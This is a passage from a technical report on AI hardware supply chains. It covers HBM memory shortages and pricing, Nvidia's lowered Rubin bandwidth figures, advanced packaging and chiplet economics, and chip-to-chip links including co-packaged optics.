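SK hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all HBM. SK hynix has 58% of the market, according to the South Korean newspaper Herald Business. Samsung and Micron both want their share of HBM sales to match their share of all DRAM sales, which in the second quarter of 2026 was 39% for Samsung and 25% for Micron. If both succeeded, SK hynix would have at most 36% of the HBM market. Micron may find this harder than Samsung, because SemiAnalysis considered it effectively eliminated as a supplier of HBM4 for Rubin.

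All three are producing as much as they can. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* cites a report that they have sold all their HBM output through 2027. SK hynix's chief executive expects the shortage to be worst in 2027 and supply to remain tight until 2030.

HBM also takes factory space away from ordinary memory. Micron has said that HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of DDR5, the standard memory for PCs and servers. A factory that switches wafers to HBM therefore makes fewer bits in total.

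Omdia and JPMorgan forecast that DRAM demand will grow by 32.5% in 2026 and 34.4% in 2027, while supply grows by about 22% a year, according to Herald Business. If supply and demand were equal at the start, demand would exceed supply by about a fifth after two years. Elon Musk estimated that demand for memory is growing far faster, by 200% a year or more.

Memory prices have risen sharply. The research firm SigmaIntel projects memory sales of about $960 billion in 2026, 3.9 times as high as in 2025. If the amount of memory sold grows by 22%, the average price per bit would rise to about 3.2 times its 2025 level. This is a rough estimate because it combines DRAM with flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off.

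Rising prices for ordinary memory also strengthen HBM suppliers in negotiations. Li (2026) argues in *SK Hynix's HBM paradox*, a report for the trade publication DIGITIMES, that expensive DDR5 helps SK hynix charge more for HBM4. If a buyer refuses the higher price, SK hynix can use the same factory to make ordinary memory that sells well.

Memory is now a large part of AI operators' spending. Deloitte, as cited by Herald Business, estimates that memory, including types other than HBM, will take up 30% of large technology companies' capital spending on data centres in 2026 and 36% in 2027. That spending includes buildings and power supplies, so memory's share of the cost of a server rack should be higher. If computing equipment made up three quarters of the spending, memory would account for 40% of the equipment's cost in 2026.

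### Why Rubin's bandwidth fell

The shortage may have affected Rubin, Nvidia's newest chip. Nvidia planned a memory bandwidth of 13 TB/s when it announced the chip in 2025. It raised the target to 20.5 TB/s that September and to 22 TB/s in January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. SemiAnalysis wrote that Nvidia was trying to catch up with AMD's next accelerator.

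Rubin has eight stacks of HBM4. For them to deliver 22 TB/s, each pin would have to run at about 10.7 gigabits per second, a third faster than the HBM4 standard requires. According to the research firm TrendForce, cited by TechRadar, all three suppliers had to redesign their chips to meet Nvidia's demands. SemiAnalysis expected the first Rubins to reach only about 20 TB/s.

Nvidia's datasheet of June 2026 still listed 22 TB/s, with a note that the figures were preliminary. In September, Nvidia changed the product page to 19.2 TB/s without an announcement:

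| Specification | Datasheet, June 2026 | Current product page | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth per GPU | 22 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | −13% |
| Memory bandwidth per rack of 72 GPUs | 1,580 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s | −11% |
| Memory capacity per GPU | 288 GB | 288 GB | none |
| Dense 4-bit operations per GPU | 35,000 trillion per second | 35,000 trillion per second | none |

ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* puts the new rate at 9.375 gigabits per second per pin. At that rate, each stack delivers 2,048 × 9.375 ÷ 8 = 2,400 gigabytes per second, and eight stacks deliver exactly 19.2 TB/s. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* reports a larger reduction, from 11.7 to 9.6 gigabits per second. The Hardwareluxx figures may be the speeds Nvidia required from suppliers, which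 would leave a margin above the speed at which the GPU runs the memory.

Nvidia called the earlier figures "preliminary architectural targets" and said the new ones reflect what the system sustains in volume production, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026). IT之家's *英伟达下调 Rubin GPU 系统 HBM 与 NVLink 带宽，网络带宽提升* suggests that the lower speed will let more HBM4 stacks qualify, so Nvidia can build more GPUs. Nvidia hasn't confirmed that supply was the reason for the cut.

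The model in the roofline example has 35 billion 16-bit weights. With the cut, reading them all takes 3.6 milliseconds per token instead of 3.2, or about 15% longer. Rubin would still be nearly six times as fast as the H100 at this task. Training usually depends more on arithmetic, so the cut should affect it less.

Nvidia's standard board with eight Rubin GPUs lost more: its total bandwidth fell from 176 to 130 TB/s, and its capacity from 2.3 to 2 terabytes. TechRadar suggests each GPU may have eight smaller stacks or only seven working ones. Seven stacks of 36 gigabytes would give 252 gigabytes per GPU, or about 2 terabytes for the board.

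AMD chose more stacks instead of faster pins. Its MI455X has twelve stacks, which deliver 23.3 TB/s at only 7.6 gigabits per second per pin. That is 21% more bandwidth than Rubin, but it requires 50% more memory. AMD can use stacks that Nvidia would reject as too slow, but it has to buy more of them while HBM is scarce.

Scarcity may also limit the memory in Nvidia's next product, Rubin Ultra, which was planned with 16 stacks of HBM4E totaling 1 terabyte. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Nvidia has tested versions with only 192 or 256 gigabytes, and some with HBM4 instead of HBM4E. Both capacities are below the ordinary Rubin's 288 gigabytes. High AI demand pays for the development of faster memory, but it can also leave each chip with less memory than its designers wanted.

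### If AI companies stopped buying chips

If all AI chip purchases collapsed, memory makers would have a strong reason to return HBM wafers to ordinary memory. For a company that uses 20% of its DRAM wafers for HBM, switching all of those wafers back would raise its output of ordinary memory by 25%, slightly more than a normal year's growth.

The extra memory would enter a weak market, because AI companies also buy a lot of ordinary memory. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has up to 54 terabytes of LPDDR5X, a low-power memory also used in phones and laptops, compared with 20.7 terabytes of HBM. Prices and profits would probably fall across the industry, leaving memory makers with less money for development and little reason to spend it on faster HBM. The race to 22 TB/s supports this view, since Nvidia's rivalry with AMD led suppliers to go beyond a standard less than a year old.

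HBM uses the same memory cells as ordinary DRAM, so progress could continue even if AI demand fell, because makers of phones, PCs and servers would still pay for denser cells. Competition could also stay strong. The Chinese company CXMT sold about eight times as much DRAM in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier and reached 7% of the market. It competes in ordinary memory, so its rivals would lose customers if they stopped improving their cells.

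But denser cells mainly increase capacity and reduce the cost per bit. Bandwidth depends on the base die and the number and speed of the pins, and HBM customers pay for most of that work. A company could keep improving its cells for phones while postponing the next generation of HBM.

The history of the HBM standards gives some idea of how much progress might slow. Bandwidth per stack grew about 25% a year between the first HBM standard and HBM3, and 33% a year between HBM3 and HBM4. If progress returned to the earlier rate, bandwidth would double every 3.1 years instead of every 2.5. Even the earlier rate may be too optimistic, because AI companies were already buying GPUs with HBM2 before 2022. These growth rates are based on the dates of the standards rather than the products.

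Cheaper HBM might attract some new customers. AMD used HBM in gaming cards before AI companies bid up the price, and SPHBM4 would reduce packaging costs. But these customers would mostly want HBM4 at a lower price, not a faster, more expensive successor.

HBM4E would probably still reach the market after a collapse in AI demand, since samples already exist. HBM5 could arrive years late, and work on custom base dies would probably stop because they have no buyers outside AI. Growth in memory bandwidth would therefore slow more than growth in memory capacity.

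### If only frontier training stopped

A halt to frontier training alone would have a much smaller effect. Memory bandwidth usually limits text generation, so operators would still pay for more bandwidth. They might even want more HBM per unit of arithmetic, as in AMD's design.

The shortage would also cushion a fall in orders. Nexithon Technologies, an investment site, reports that SK hynix has more than twice as many HBM orders as it can fill. By that figure, customers could cancel half of their orders and its factories would still be full. But buyers often order more than they need during a shortage to try to get enough, so real demand may be much lower than the orders placed.

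Inference customers could also move some of their work to chips that need less HBM, such as Groq's, which hold model weights in fast memory on the processor itself. NVIDIA projects that adding racks of these chips to a Rubin system will raise output per megawatt up to 35 times for models with a trillion weights. The Rubin GPUs in such a system still need HBM, but operators could buy less of it for each token.

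## Advanced packaging and who buys it

Advanced packaging provides the thousands of short wires between HBM and the processor. It also lets manufacturers build processors larger than any single die.

### The size limit on one die

A lithography machine projects a pattern from a mask onto a silicon wafer, one rectangle at a time. The largest rectangle is 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, according to *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*, a product page from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced of these machines. Engineers call this the reticle limit, after another word for the mask, and a die normally has to fit inside it.

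The limit will soon tighten. ASML's newest machines, called High-NA, print finer details but cover only 26 by 16.5 millimetres at a time, according to van Gerven's *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks* (2024). TechSpot reports that TSMC expects to use them in volume from 2030, while the larger masks needed to restore the full area won't be ready until 2033. Between those dates, designers of large chips may have to align two exposures exactly, avoid the new machines or split the chip into smaller dies.

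### Why large dies yield badly

Dust and small printing errors leave defects scattered across every wafer, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield* gives the simplest formula for the share of dies without a defect, the Poisson model:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

TSMC reported 0.09 defects per square centimetre for its 7 nm process three quarters after volume production began, according to Cutress (2020), in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*. At that density, the formula gives the following results for the same area of silicon:

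| | Dies of 800 mm² | Dies of 400 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Dies made | 100 | 200 |
| Yield | 49% | 70% |
| Good dies | 49 | 140 |
| Products with 800 mm² of silicon | 49 | 70 |

The gain of more than 40% depends on testing the small dies before joining them. If a manufacturer joined untested dies, a pair would work only if both were good, so the share of working pairs would again be 49% (70% × 70%).

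The Poisson model exaggerates the problem because defects tend to cluster, so some dies have several and others have none. Both cost models discussed below use a formula that accounts for clustering. With moderate clustering (a parameter of 3), the large dies would yield 52% and the gain from splitting them would fall to about 36%.

Designers can also switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the rest. The American company Cerebras makes a chip of 462 square centimetres, almost as big as a wafer. Under the Poisson model, its chance of having no defects is about one in a quintillion, but Cerebras can still sell it because it consists of tiny cores that can be disabled individually. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) estimates that defects disable at most 2.2 square millimetres of this chip and 361 square millimetres on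 a whole wafer of H100s, less than half of one H100. This estimate assumes that every defect falls in a part the chip can do without. Even so, yield is a weaker reason to split a GPU than the Poisson model suggests, and the reticle limit is a stronger reason than yield.

### Interposers and bridges

TSMC's main method for AI chips is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". It works as follows:

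1. TSMC prints fine wiring on a silicon wafer and adds vertical connections through it. This layer is the interposer. It needs no transistors, so an old, cheap process is good enough.
2. It places tested processor dies and HBM stacks on the interposer and joins them with microscopic bumps of solder.
3. It cuts the wafer into separate assemblies.
4. It mounts each assembly on an organic substrate, whose coarser wiring leads to the circuit board.

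An interposer can be larger than 858 square millimetres because its wires are coarse enough to continue from one exposure to the next. But a large sheet of silicon is expensive and fragile. A newer version, CoWoS-L, uses an organic layer with small silicon bridges only where two dies need dense wiring. Intel's rival method, EMIB, puts the bridges in the substrate and uses no interposer.

The first customers for interposers did not use them for AI. In 2011 Xilinx, which made programmable logic chips, put four dies side by side on a TSMC interposer because a single die of that size would have had too low a yield. AMD used an interposer in its 2015 Fiji graphics cards to connect the GPU to HBM. In 2016 Nvidia adopted CoWoS for the P100, which it sold for both scientific computing and AI.

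### Chiplets

A chiplet is a small die that does part of the work of a larger chip. Companies have put several dies in one package for decades, but AMD made it the normal way to build server processors. Its first EPYC processors, in 2017, combined four identical dies. From 2019 AMD made the processor cores at 7 nm and the input and output circuits on a separate die in an older process, because those circuits gain little from smaller transistors. AMD also uses the same core dies in desktop processors, which spreads the design cost over more sales.

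Chiplets don't always save money. Feng and Ma (2022), in *Chiplet Actuary*, modelled AMD's design and found that it cut the cost of the dies by up to half, but that packaging then made up 30% of the cost of the 16-core version. They put the space taken up by the links between chiplets at 10% of each die. For a single 800-square-millimetre product at 5 nm, splitting the chip in two paid off only after about two million units, because each chiplet design has its own mask and engineering costs.

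The savings are harder to achieve with a silicon interposer. Feng and Ma estimate that for 900 square millimetres of 7 nm silicon, packaging can cost as much as the chips. Part of that cost comes from failed assemblies, since a bad bond can ruin several good dies.

*CATCH* (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025) used a similar model to look for the cheapest way to divide an 800-square-millimetre processor into chiplets. The cheapest design had nine chiplets of 88 square millimetres each at 3 nm, and four of 200 square millimetres each at 40 nm, where silicon is much cheaper. However, the model assumed 0.5 defects per square centimetre, more than five times TSMC's figure, and a higher defect rate favours smaller dies. The study also compared only designs with four or more chiplets, so one or two larger dies might have been cheaper at 40 nm.

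A phone processor of about 100 square millimetres would gain little from being split into smaller dies. At TSMC's defect density, 91% of dies that size are good. Splitting them in two would raise that to 96%, but the links between the halves would take up 10% of the area, more than the higher yield would save.

### Hybrid bonding

Hybrid bonding stacks one die on another and joins their copper wiring directly, without solder:

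1. The manufacturer polishes both surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat, with copper pads set slightly below the surrounding glass-like insulator.
2. It presses them together, and the insulators stick to each other.
3. It heats the stack. Copper expands more than the insulator, so the pads meet and fuse.

Solder bumps can short-circuit if they are too close together. Copper pads can be about 10 micrometres apart, compared with about 40 for solder bumps, so 16 times as many fit in the same area.

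The surfaces have to be extremely clean because silicon is so stiff that a tiny particle can hold the dies apart over an area much wider than itself. In Graening and colleagues' model, the share of bonds without this defect is 1 ÷ (1 + particles per cm² × bonded area). With an illustrative 0.1 particles per square centimetre, 96% of 40-square-millimetre dies would bond successfully, but only 56% of 800-square-millimetre dies would.

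Small products therefore came first. In 2016 Sony began selling camera sensors that used copper-to-copper bonds to join the light-sensitive layer to the processing circuits beneath it. In 2022 AMD used the method to add an extra layer of fast memory (cache) to server and gaming processors. The British company Graphcore used it in an AI accelerator, the Bow, the same year, and AMD used it in its MI300 in 2023.

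Stacking two dies that both do heavy computing is harder, because the lower one may overheat and the upper one must still get enough power. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*, many designs put only cache in the bottom die for this reason. A14 is TSMC's process for 2028, and the company plans to stack two A14 dies from 2029 (TSMC, 2026). That would give 1.8 times as many connections per unit of area as stacking two 2 nm dies.

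### Who buys the capacity

TSMC publishes no breakdown of CoWoS by customer. Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026) reports that high-performance computing brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and smartphones 21%. High-performance computing includes processors for PCs and ordinary servers as well as AI chips, and the figures cover all of TSMC's business, not only packaging. TSMC's chief financial officer said on the October earnings call that demand for CoWoS remained strong and that the company would work with customers to provide enough of it, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

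Analysts and the trade press have to estimate the rest. They count capacity in wafers, each of which holds several packages. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* cites Taiwanese press reports of 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 260,000 at the end of 2028. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports market talk of 200,000 a month or more in 2027. DIGITIMES's research arm expects demand in 2027 to average 180,000 a month, or 2.165 million wafers for the year, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*.

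Nvidia booked 800,000 to 850,000 wafers for 2026, more than half of the total, according to a DIGITIMES report cited by Zuhair, in *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*. DIGITIMES expects it to need another 400,000 in 2027. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* gives estimates for AMD. Broadcom and MediaTek, which help Google turn its TPU designs into finished chips, appear together in the DIGITIMES forecast:

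| Customer | Wafers in 2026 | Share | Wafers in 2027 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 800,000–850,000 | over 50% | about 1.2 million | about 55% |
| Broadcom and MediaTek | – | – | 393,000 | 18% |
| AMD | 130,000 | 9% | 530,000 | 20% |

The shares for 2027 don't all use the same total. AMD's 530,000 wafers would be 20% of about 2.65 million, but DIGITIMES' total for TSMC is 2.165 million. If AMD took 530,000 of that smaller total, almost nothing would be left for Amazon and everyone else. AMD's figure may include packages that other companies assemble. DIGITIMES expects two such companies, ASE and Amkor, to handle 466,000 wafers of CoWoS-like work in 2027, 5.5 times as many as in 2026. Adding those to its TSMC figure gives 2.63 million, close to the 2.65 million that AMD's share implies.

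Forecasts also differ on Nvidia's share. Morgan Stanley expects it to fall in 2027, according to *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026), while the DIGITIMES figures show it roughly unchanged.

AI accelerators use most of these wafers, but use by other chips is growing significantly. AMD's next server processor, Venice, and Nvidia's Vera processor both use CoWoS or similar packaging. Both are still tied to AI. Vera runs alongside Nvidia's GPUs, and Morgan Stanley attributes AMD's growth to demand for processors that run AI agents.

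Apple is TSMC's other dominant customer for advanced processes and packaging (Chen 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). Since 2016, TSMC has packaged Apple's phone processors with InFO, a thinner and cheaper method that replaces the silicon interposer with a few layers of fine wiring. Phone sales therefore help fund packaging research too, though mostly to make packages thin and cheap.

### What Blackwell's second die buys

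In 2022, Apple joined two dies with a 2.5 TB/s link to make the M1 Ultra, a desktop processor, before Nvidia joined Blackwell's two dies with a 10 TB/s link.

Nvidia used packaging to get past the reticle limit, not to improve yield. Each Blackwell die is about as large as lithography machines can print, so it is just as likely to contain a defect as an H100. By Epoch AI's figures, the B200 performs 2.2 times as many 16-bit operations per second as the H100 but only 1.1 times as many per die, so nearly all the gain in that format comes from the second die.

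To see whether joining two dies saves money, compare them with the same dies in separate packages. *Sangam* (2025), a proposal for a different kind of accelerator, includes a rough estimate of what an H100 costs to make: $486 for the GPU die, $408 for the interposer, $1,760 for each of six HBM stacks and $500 for assembly, with 97% of assemblies working. The table doubles everything except assembly for the joined pair:

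| Cost | Two separate packages | One joined package |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPU dies | $970 | $970 |
| Interposers | $820 | $820 |
| Twelve HBM stacks | $21,120 | $21,120 |
| Assembly | $1,000 | $500 |
| Failed assemblies | $740 | $720 |
| Total | $24,650 | $24,130 |

Joining the dies saves about 2%. The saving would disappear if only 95% of the larger packages worked, instead of 97%. TSMC claims a yield above 98% for its largest current packages, according to Tom's Hardware, so the saving may be real. The individual costs are uncertain, and memory prices have since changed, but the saving stays small as long as memory makes up most of the total cost.

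The joined pair can still be worth more to a buyer if it spends less time moving data between dies. Suppose two dies calculate for 1 millisecond and then exchange 1 gigabyte of results. The exchange takes 0.1 milliseconds over Blackwell's internal link and 0.56 over the 1.8 TB/s links between separate GPUs, so the pair would finish each step 1.4 times as fast in one package as in two. If the program can send results while it calculates, both versions take about 1 millisecond and the single package has no speed advantage.

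So the second die mainly increases performance per package. Its effect on performance per dollar depends on the program and on Nvidia's prices. In 16-bit arithmetic, the B200 delivers more performance per dollar than the H100 only if it costs less than 2.2 times as much.

Packaging probably does more for performance per dollar by connecting HBM. An RTX 4090 gaming card has twelve ordinary graphics memory chips, each with 32 pins running at 21 gigabits per second per pin, which gives about 1 TB/s in total. The H100's HBM delivers 3.35 TB/s. By *Sangam*'s figures, the interposer and assembly cost about $900 per H100, or 3.5% of the $26,000 that Epoch AI gives as the chip's 2025 price. The HBM itself adds much more to the cost, but a program limited by memory speed would run more than three times as fast as on the RTX 4090.

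### Larger packages

TSMC measures packages by how many reticle-sized areas the interposer covers. It now makes packages of 5.5 reticles and plans 9.5 in 2027 and 14 in 2028. The 14-reticle version would hold about ten large processor dies and 20 HBM stacks. TSMC also expects to offer SoW-X in 2029. It would cover 40 reticles, almost half the area of a wafer.

TSMC estimates that a top package in 2029 could hold 48 times as many computing transistors as one from 2024. According to Tom's Hardware, a factor of 4 comes from denser transistors and a factor of 12 from using 24 dies instead of 2. The comparison overstates the gain because it starts from 7 nm dies, although Nvidia was already using a newer process in 2024. Tom's Hardware also expects such packages to cost about ten times as much. Transistors per dollar would then rise by a factor of only 4.8, little more than the factor of 4 from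 denser transistors alone.

Large interposers also fit badly on round wafers. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for ten square interposers of 5.5 reticles but only three of 14 reticles, which would leave about half the wafer unused. Rectangular panels waste less. A panel of 510 by 515 millimetres, a common size, could hold 16 of the 14-reticle interposers, which would cover 73% of its area. Large packages also tend to warp as they heat up because their materials expand at different rates.

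### What would continue without AI buyers

Hybrid bonding depends least on AI. Camera makers want better sensors, and AMD sells processors with stacked cache to gamers, so both have reason to pay for cleaner surfaces and smaller pads. Stacking two hot processor dies has fewer buyers outside AI and might be delayed if AI demand fell.

Chiplets would also continue, because AMD and Intel sell enough server and desktop processors to recover the design costs. Phone makers would keep improving thin packages but would have little reason to split their processors into chiplets. Moderately sized interposers and bridges would have far fewer buyers, but would still be used in programmable logic, network equipment, supercomputers and servers.

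The largest packages have almost no market outside AI. TSMC says it is enlarging CoWoS "to support AI demand", and it introduced the wafer-sized technology behind SoW-X as a way to meet the future AI needs of the biggest data-centre operators (TSMC, 2024). Larger masks for High-NA machines depend less clearly on AI demand. They matter most for very large AI dies, but ASML expects them to make the machines 40% more productive, which would help every customer.

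Panels have a wider market than very large interposers. Samsung used panel packaging for a smartwatch processor in 2018, and DIGITIMES expects AMD to use a panel process from the Taiwanese company Powertech for some Venice processors in the second half of 2027. If AI demand fell, companies could therefore keep developing panels for cheaper, smaller packages, but panels for 14-reticle interposers would lose their customers.

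If companies stopped only frontier training, operators would still want large packages for inference, since a model runs faster when more of it fits in memory close to the processor. If all AI chip purchases collapsed, TSMC could quickly stop expanding. Chen reports that packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, which means much of the capacity planned for late 2027 and 2028 doesn't exist yet. The finished lines would remain, and makers of server and network chips could probably get cheaper packaging from them.

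## Links between chips and co-packaged optics

Packaging can join a few dies, but the largest models still don't fit in one package. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.6 terabytes at NVFP4's 4.5 bits each. Storing them takes six Rubin GPUs, before counting the memory needed for users' text. The chips exchange results many times for each token, so slow links leave them idle.

### Dividing a model among chips

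Engineers combine several ways of dividing the work:

- In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and trains on different examples. The groups exchange gradients once per batch.
- In pipeline parallelism, each group holds a few consecutive layers and passes its output to the next group. This needs little traffic, but some chips wait at the start and end of each batch. With 16 groups and a batch cut into 64 portions, the waiting adds (16 − 1) ÷ 64, or 23%, to the computing time.
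- In tensor parallelism, each chip holds a slice of every matrix. Suppose an output is the sum 2 + 12 + 30 + 56. If two chips each hold half the weights, one gets 14 and the other 86, and they have to combine these partial totals to get 100.
- In expert parallelism, chips hold different expert layers, and each token travels to the experts that the model selects for it.

Tensor parallelism needs the most frequent exchanges between chips. In Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software, it requires two exchanges per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, according to *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021).

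Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, work out the size of one exchange for Llama 3.1 405B. Eight chips process 8,192 tokens together:

1. Between layers, the model represents each token as 16,384 numbers of two bytes each. The whole table takes up 8,192 × 16,384 × 2 bytes, or 268 megabytes.
2. Each chip has a table of partial totals. The chips form a ring, cut the tables into eight pieces and pass the pieces around, adding as they go. They then pass the finished totals around. Each chip sends 14 pieces, or 470 megabytes.

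The model has 126 layers, so the forward calculation needs 252 exchanges, and each chip sends 118 gigabytes in total. On Rubin GPUs, the arithmetic would take 0.21 seconds at the peak 16-bit rate. Sending the data would take another 0.08 seconds over NVLink, Nvidia's link between GPUs, or 0.53 seconds over the network between racks. Over the slower connection, the chips would spend more time communicating than calculating, unless the software could do both at once.

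Nvidia reduces this traffic by doing the additions inside its switches, so each chip sends its table once and gets the total back. Dally said in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* that this halves the communication. The saving is 43% for a ring of eight chips and approaches half for larger groups.

Text generation depends more on delay than on bandwidth, because the table for a single token is only 33 kilobytes. Xu and colleagues calculate that each exchange must finish within 4 to 10 microseconds for the model to produce a token every 10 to 25 milliseconds and spend at most a tenth of that time on exchanges. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues, 2025) gives delays of 0.1 to 0.25 microseconds on scale-up links and 2 to 10 microseconds on the network between racks. The ring's 14 steps would therefore take at most 3.5 microseconds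 on scale-up links and at least 28 on the network, excluding software delays.

### NVLink and the 72-GPU rack

Operators therefore keep tensor parallelism on the scale-up links, usually within one rack, and use the network between racks for pipeline and data parallelism. NVIDIA lists 3 terabytes per second (TB/s) of NVLink bandwidth for each Rubin GPU, compared with 0.45 TB/s of network bandwidth, counting both directions in each figure.

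The table combines NVLink rates from Hardwareluxx with the dense 16-bit rates given earlier:

| GPU | Year | NVLink, GB/s | 16-bit operations, trillion/s | Operations per byte of NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 160 | 21 | 130 |
| V100 | 2017 | 300 | 125 | 420 |
| A100 | 2020 | 600 | 312 | 520 |
| H100 | 2022 | 900 | 990 | 1,100 |
| B200 | 2024 | 1,800 | 2,200 | 1,220 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 1,330 |

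NVLink bandwidth grew by 34% a year. It fell far behind arithmetic speed when Nvidia added matrix units, but since 2022 it has almost kept up.

The number of linked GPUs also grew. In Nvidia's first eight-GPU server, some pairs of chips had no direct NVLink connection. In a Blackwell or Rubin rack, all 72 GPUs connect to a layer of switches, so any two can communicate at the full rate. Total NVLink bandwidth rose from 7.2 TB/s in an eight-GPU H100 server to 216 TB/s in a Rubin rack. Xu and colleagues report that Nvidia has announced a system of 576 GPUs with two layers of switches.

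Nvidia lowered Rubin's listed NVLink bandwidth from 3.6 TB/s to 3 TB/s per GPU in the same edit that cut the chip's listed memory bandwidth. It had announced the higher NVLink figure in January 2026, and its NVLink page still listed that figure in August, marked as preliminary. According to TechRadar, archived copies show that the change happened between 1 and 11 September. The new rack total of 216 TB/s also works out to 3 TB/s for each of the 72 GPUs, so the lower figure is the one to use.

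Hardwareluxx reports that the main problem was signal quality, which forced Nvidia to reduce the signal frequency from 56 to 47 gigahertz. This 16% cut is close to the 17% cut in bandwidth, but Nvidia has not confirmed the explanation. At the lower bandwidth, the exchanges in the Llama example would take 79 milliseconds instead of 66.

### Rival designs

Google's TPUs use a network called ICI, which links each chip to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around to form a torus. It connects far more chips than NVLink without a central layer of switches, but data may have to take many steps from chip to chip. If Google arranged 9,216 chips as 16 × 24 × 24, the two furthest apart would be separated by 32 steps. This distance matters little when chips pass data around a ring, because each chip exchanges data only with its neighbours. Bernadskiy and colleagues note that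 expert parallelism can cause congestion on a torus because its traffic is unpredictable.

Other companies want links that work with chips from several suppliers:

| Design | Backer | Largest group | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | Nvidia | 72, with 576 announced | In use |
| ICI | Google | 9,216 | In use |
| UALink | Industry consortium | 1,024 allowed | Specifications published, products emerging |
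| SUE | Broadcom | 1,024 allowed | Supporting products available |
| ESUN | Open Compute Project | Not fixed | Specification published, products emerging |

SUE and ESUN build on Ethernet, the standard data-centre network technology, and UALink borrows parts of it. This lets them reuse existing circuits, but Xu and colleagues caution that sharing the physical layer doesn't make two designs compatible. AMD's Helios rack runs UALink over Ethernet and is rated at 3.6 TB/s per GPU, 20% more than Nvidia's Rubin. TechRadar notes that neither company's figures come from benchmarks.

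### Why copper runs out of reach

Links inside these racks are mostly copper, which is cheap and uses little power over short distances. Each connection has many parallel lanes, and the fastest lanes now carry about 200 gigabits per second each. At the high frequencies this requires, current flows only in a thin layer at the wire's surface, which raises its resistance, and the insulation absorbs more of the signal. The loss compounds with distance, so if a tenth of the signal's power survives one metre of cable, only a hundredth survives two.

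Bernadskiy and colleagues estimate that an unamplified copper cable can reach about 1 metre at 224 gigabits per second per lane, and expect only tens of centimetres at 448. Amplifying the signal extends the reach but takes more power. Dally said Nvidia packs 72 GPUs tightly together to keep the cables short.

For longer distances, operators use light. Most optical links rely on pluggable modules, which fit into sockets at the front of a switch:

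1. The switch chip sends an electrical signal across the circuit board to the module.
2. A signal processor in the module repairs the weakened signal.
3. The module uses the signal to vary the light from a laser and sends the light down a glass fibre.
4. A module at the other end converts the light back into an electrical signal.

NVIDIA puts the electrical loss in the first step at 22 decibels, which means only 0.6% of the signal's power reaches the module.

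### What co-packaged optics changes

Co-packaged optics moves the conversion between electrical and optical signals into the same package as the switch or processor chip. This shortens the electrical path, and NVIDIA says the loss falls to about 4 decibels, which leaves about 40% of the signal's power. The module's signal processor is then unnecessary.

Bernadskiy and colleagues estimate the energy per bit for each kind of link, including the circuits on the processor that drive it. The last two columns apply their estimates to Rubin's 3 TB/s, which is 24 trillion bits per second:

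| Link | Picojoules per bit | Watts per GPU | Kilowatts per 72 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluggable module | 21 | 504 | 36 |
| Pluggable without a signal processor | 13 | 312 | 22 |
| Co-packaged optics | 12 | 288 | 21 |
| Short copper | about 5 | 120 | 9 |

This explains why Nvidia stayed with copper inside the rack. The company said in 2024 that pluggable modules for a Blackwell rack's NVLink connections would have used 20 of the rack's 120 kilowatts.

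Bernadskiy and colleagues work for Lightmatter, which sells a rival design with the optics underneath the processor, so they have a reason to make ordinary co-packaged optics look inefficient. They estimate that co-packaged optics are 1.75 times as energy-efficient as pluggable modules, while Nvidia first claimed 3.5 times and now claims 5 times. Part of the gap comes from what each side counts. Without the 5 picojoules for the processor's own circuits, the Lightmatter estimates imply a figure of 2.3 times. Hengtong (2026), a supplier of optical cable, warns that savings of about 70%, equivalent to the 3.5 times figure, apply only to the optical connection and the wiring that feeds it. The saving for a whole switch or data centre is much smaller.

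Reliability may matter more than power. Lasers fail more often than copper connections, and one broken link can interrupt a training run. According to StorageReview, Nvidia's co-packaged Ethernet switches need a quarter as many lasers as conventional ones, and Nvidia claims they run ten times as long between incidents. If a data centre had 100,000 links and each failed once in 200 years on average, operators would see a failure about every 18 hours. With a tenfold improvement, they would see about one a week.

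Co-packaged optics are harder to repair, however, because the converter is part of the switch and a technician can't simply swap it out like a pluggable module. Designers therefore often keep the lasers, the parts most likely to fail, in a separate replaceable unit. Dust on a fibre connector can still cause a fault when a technician replaces that unit.

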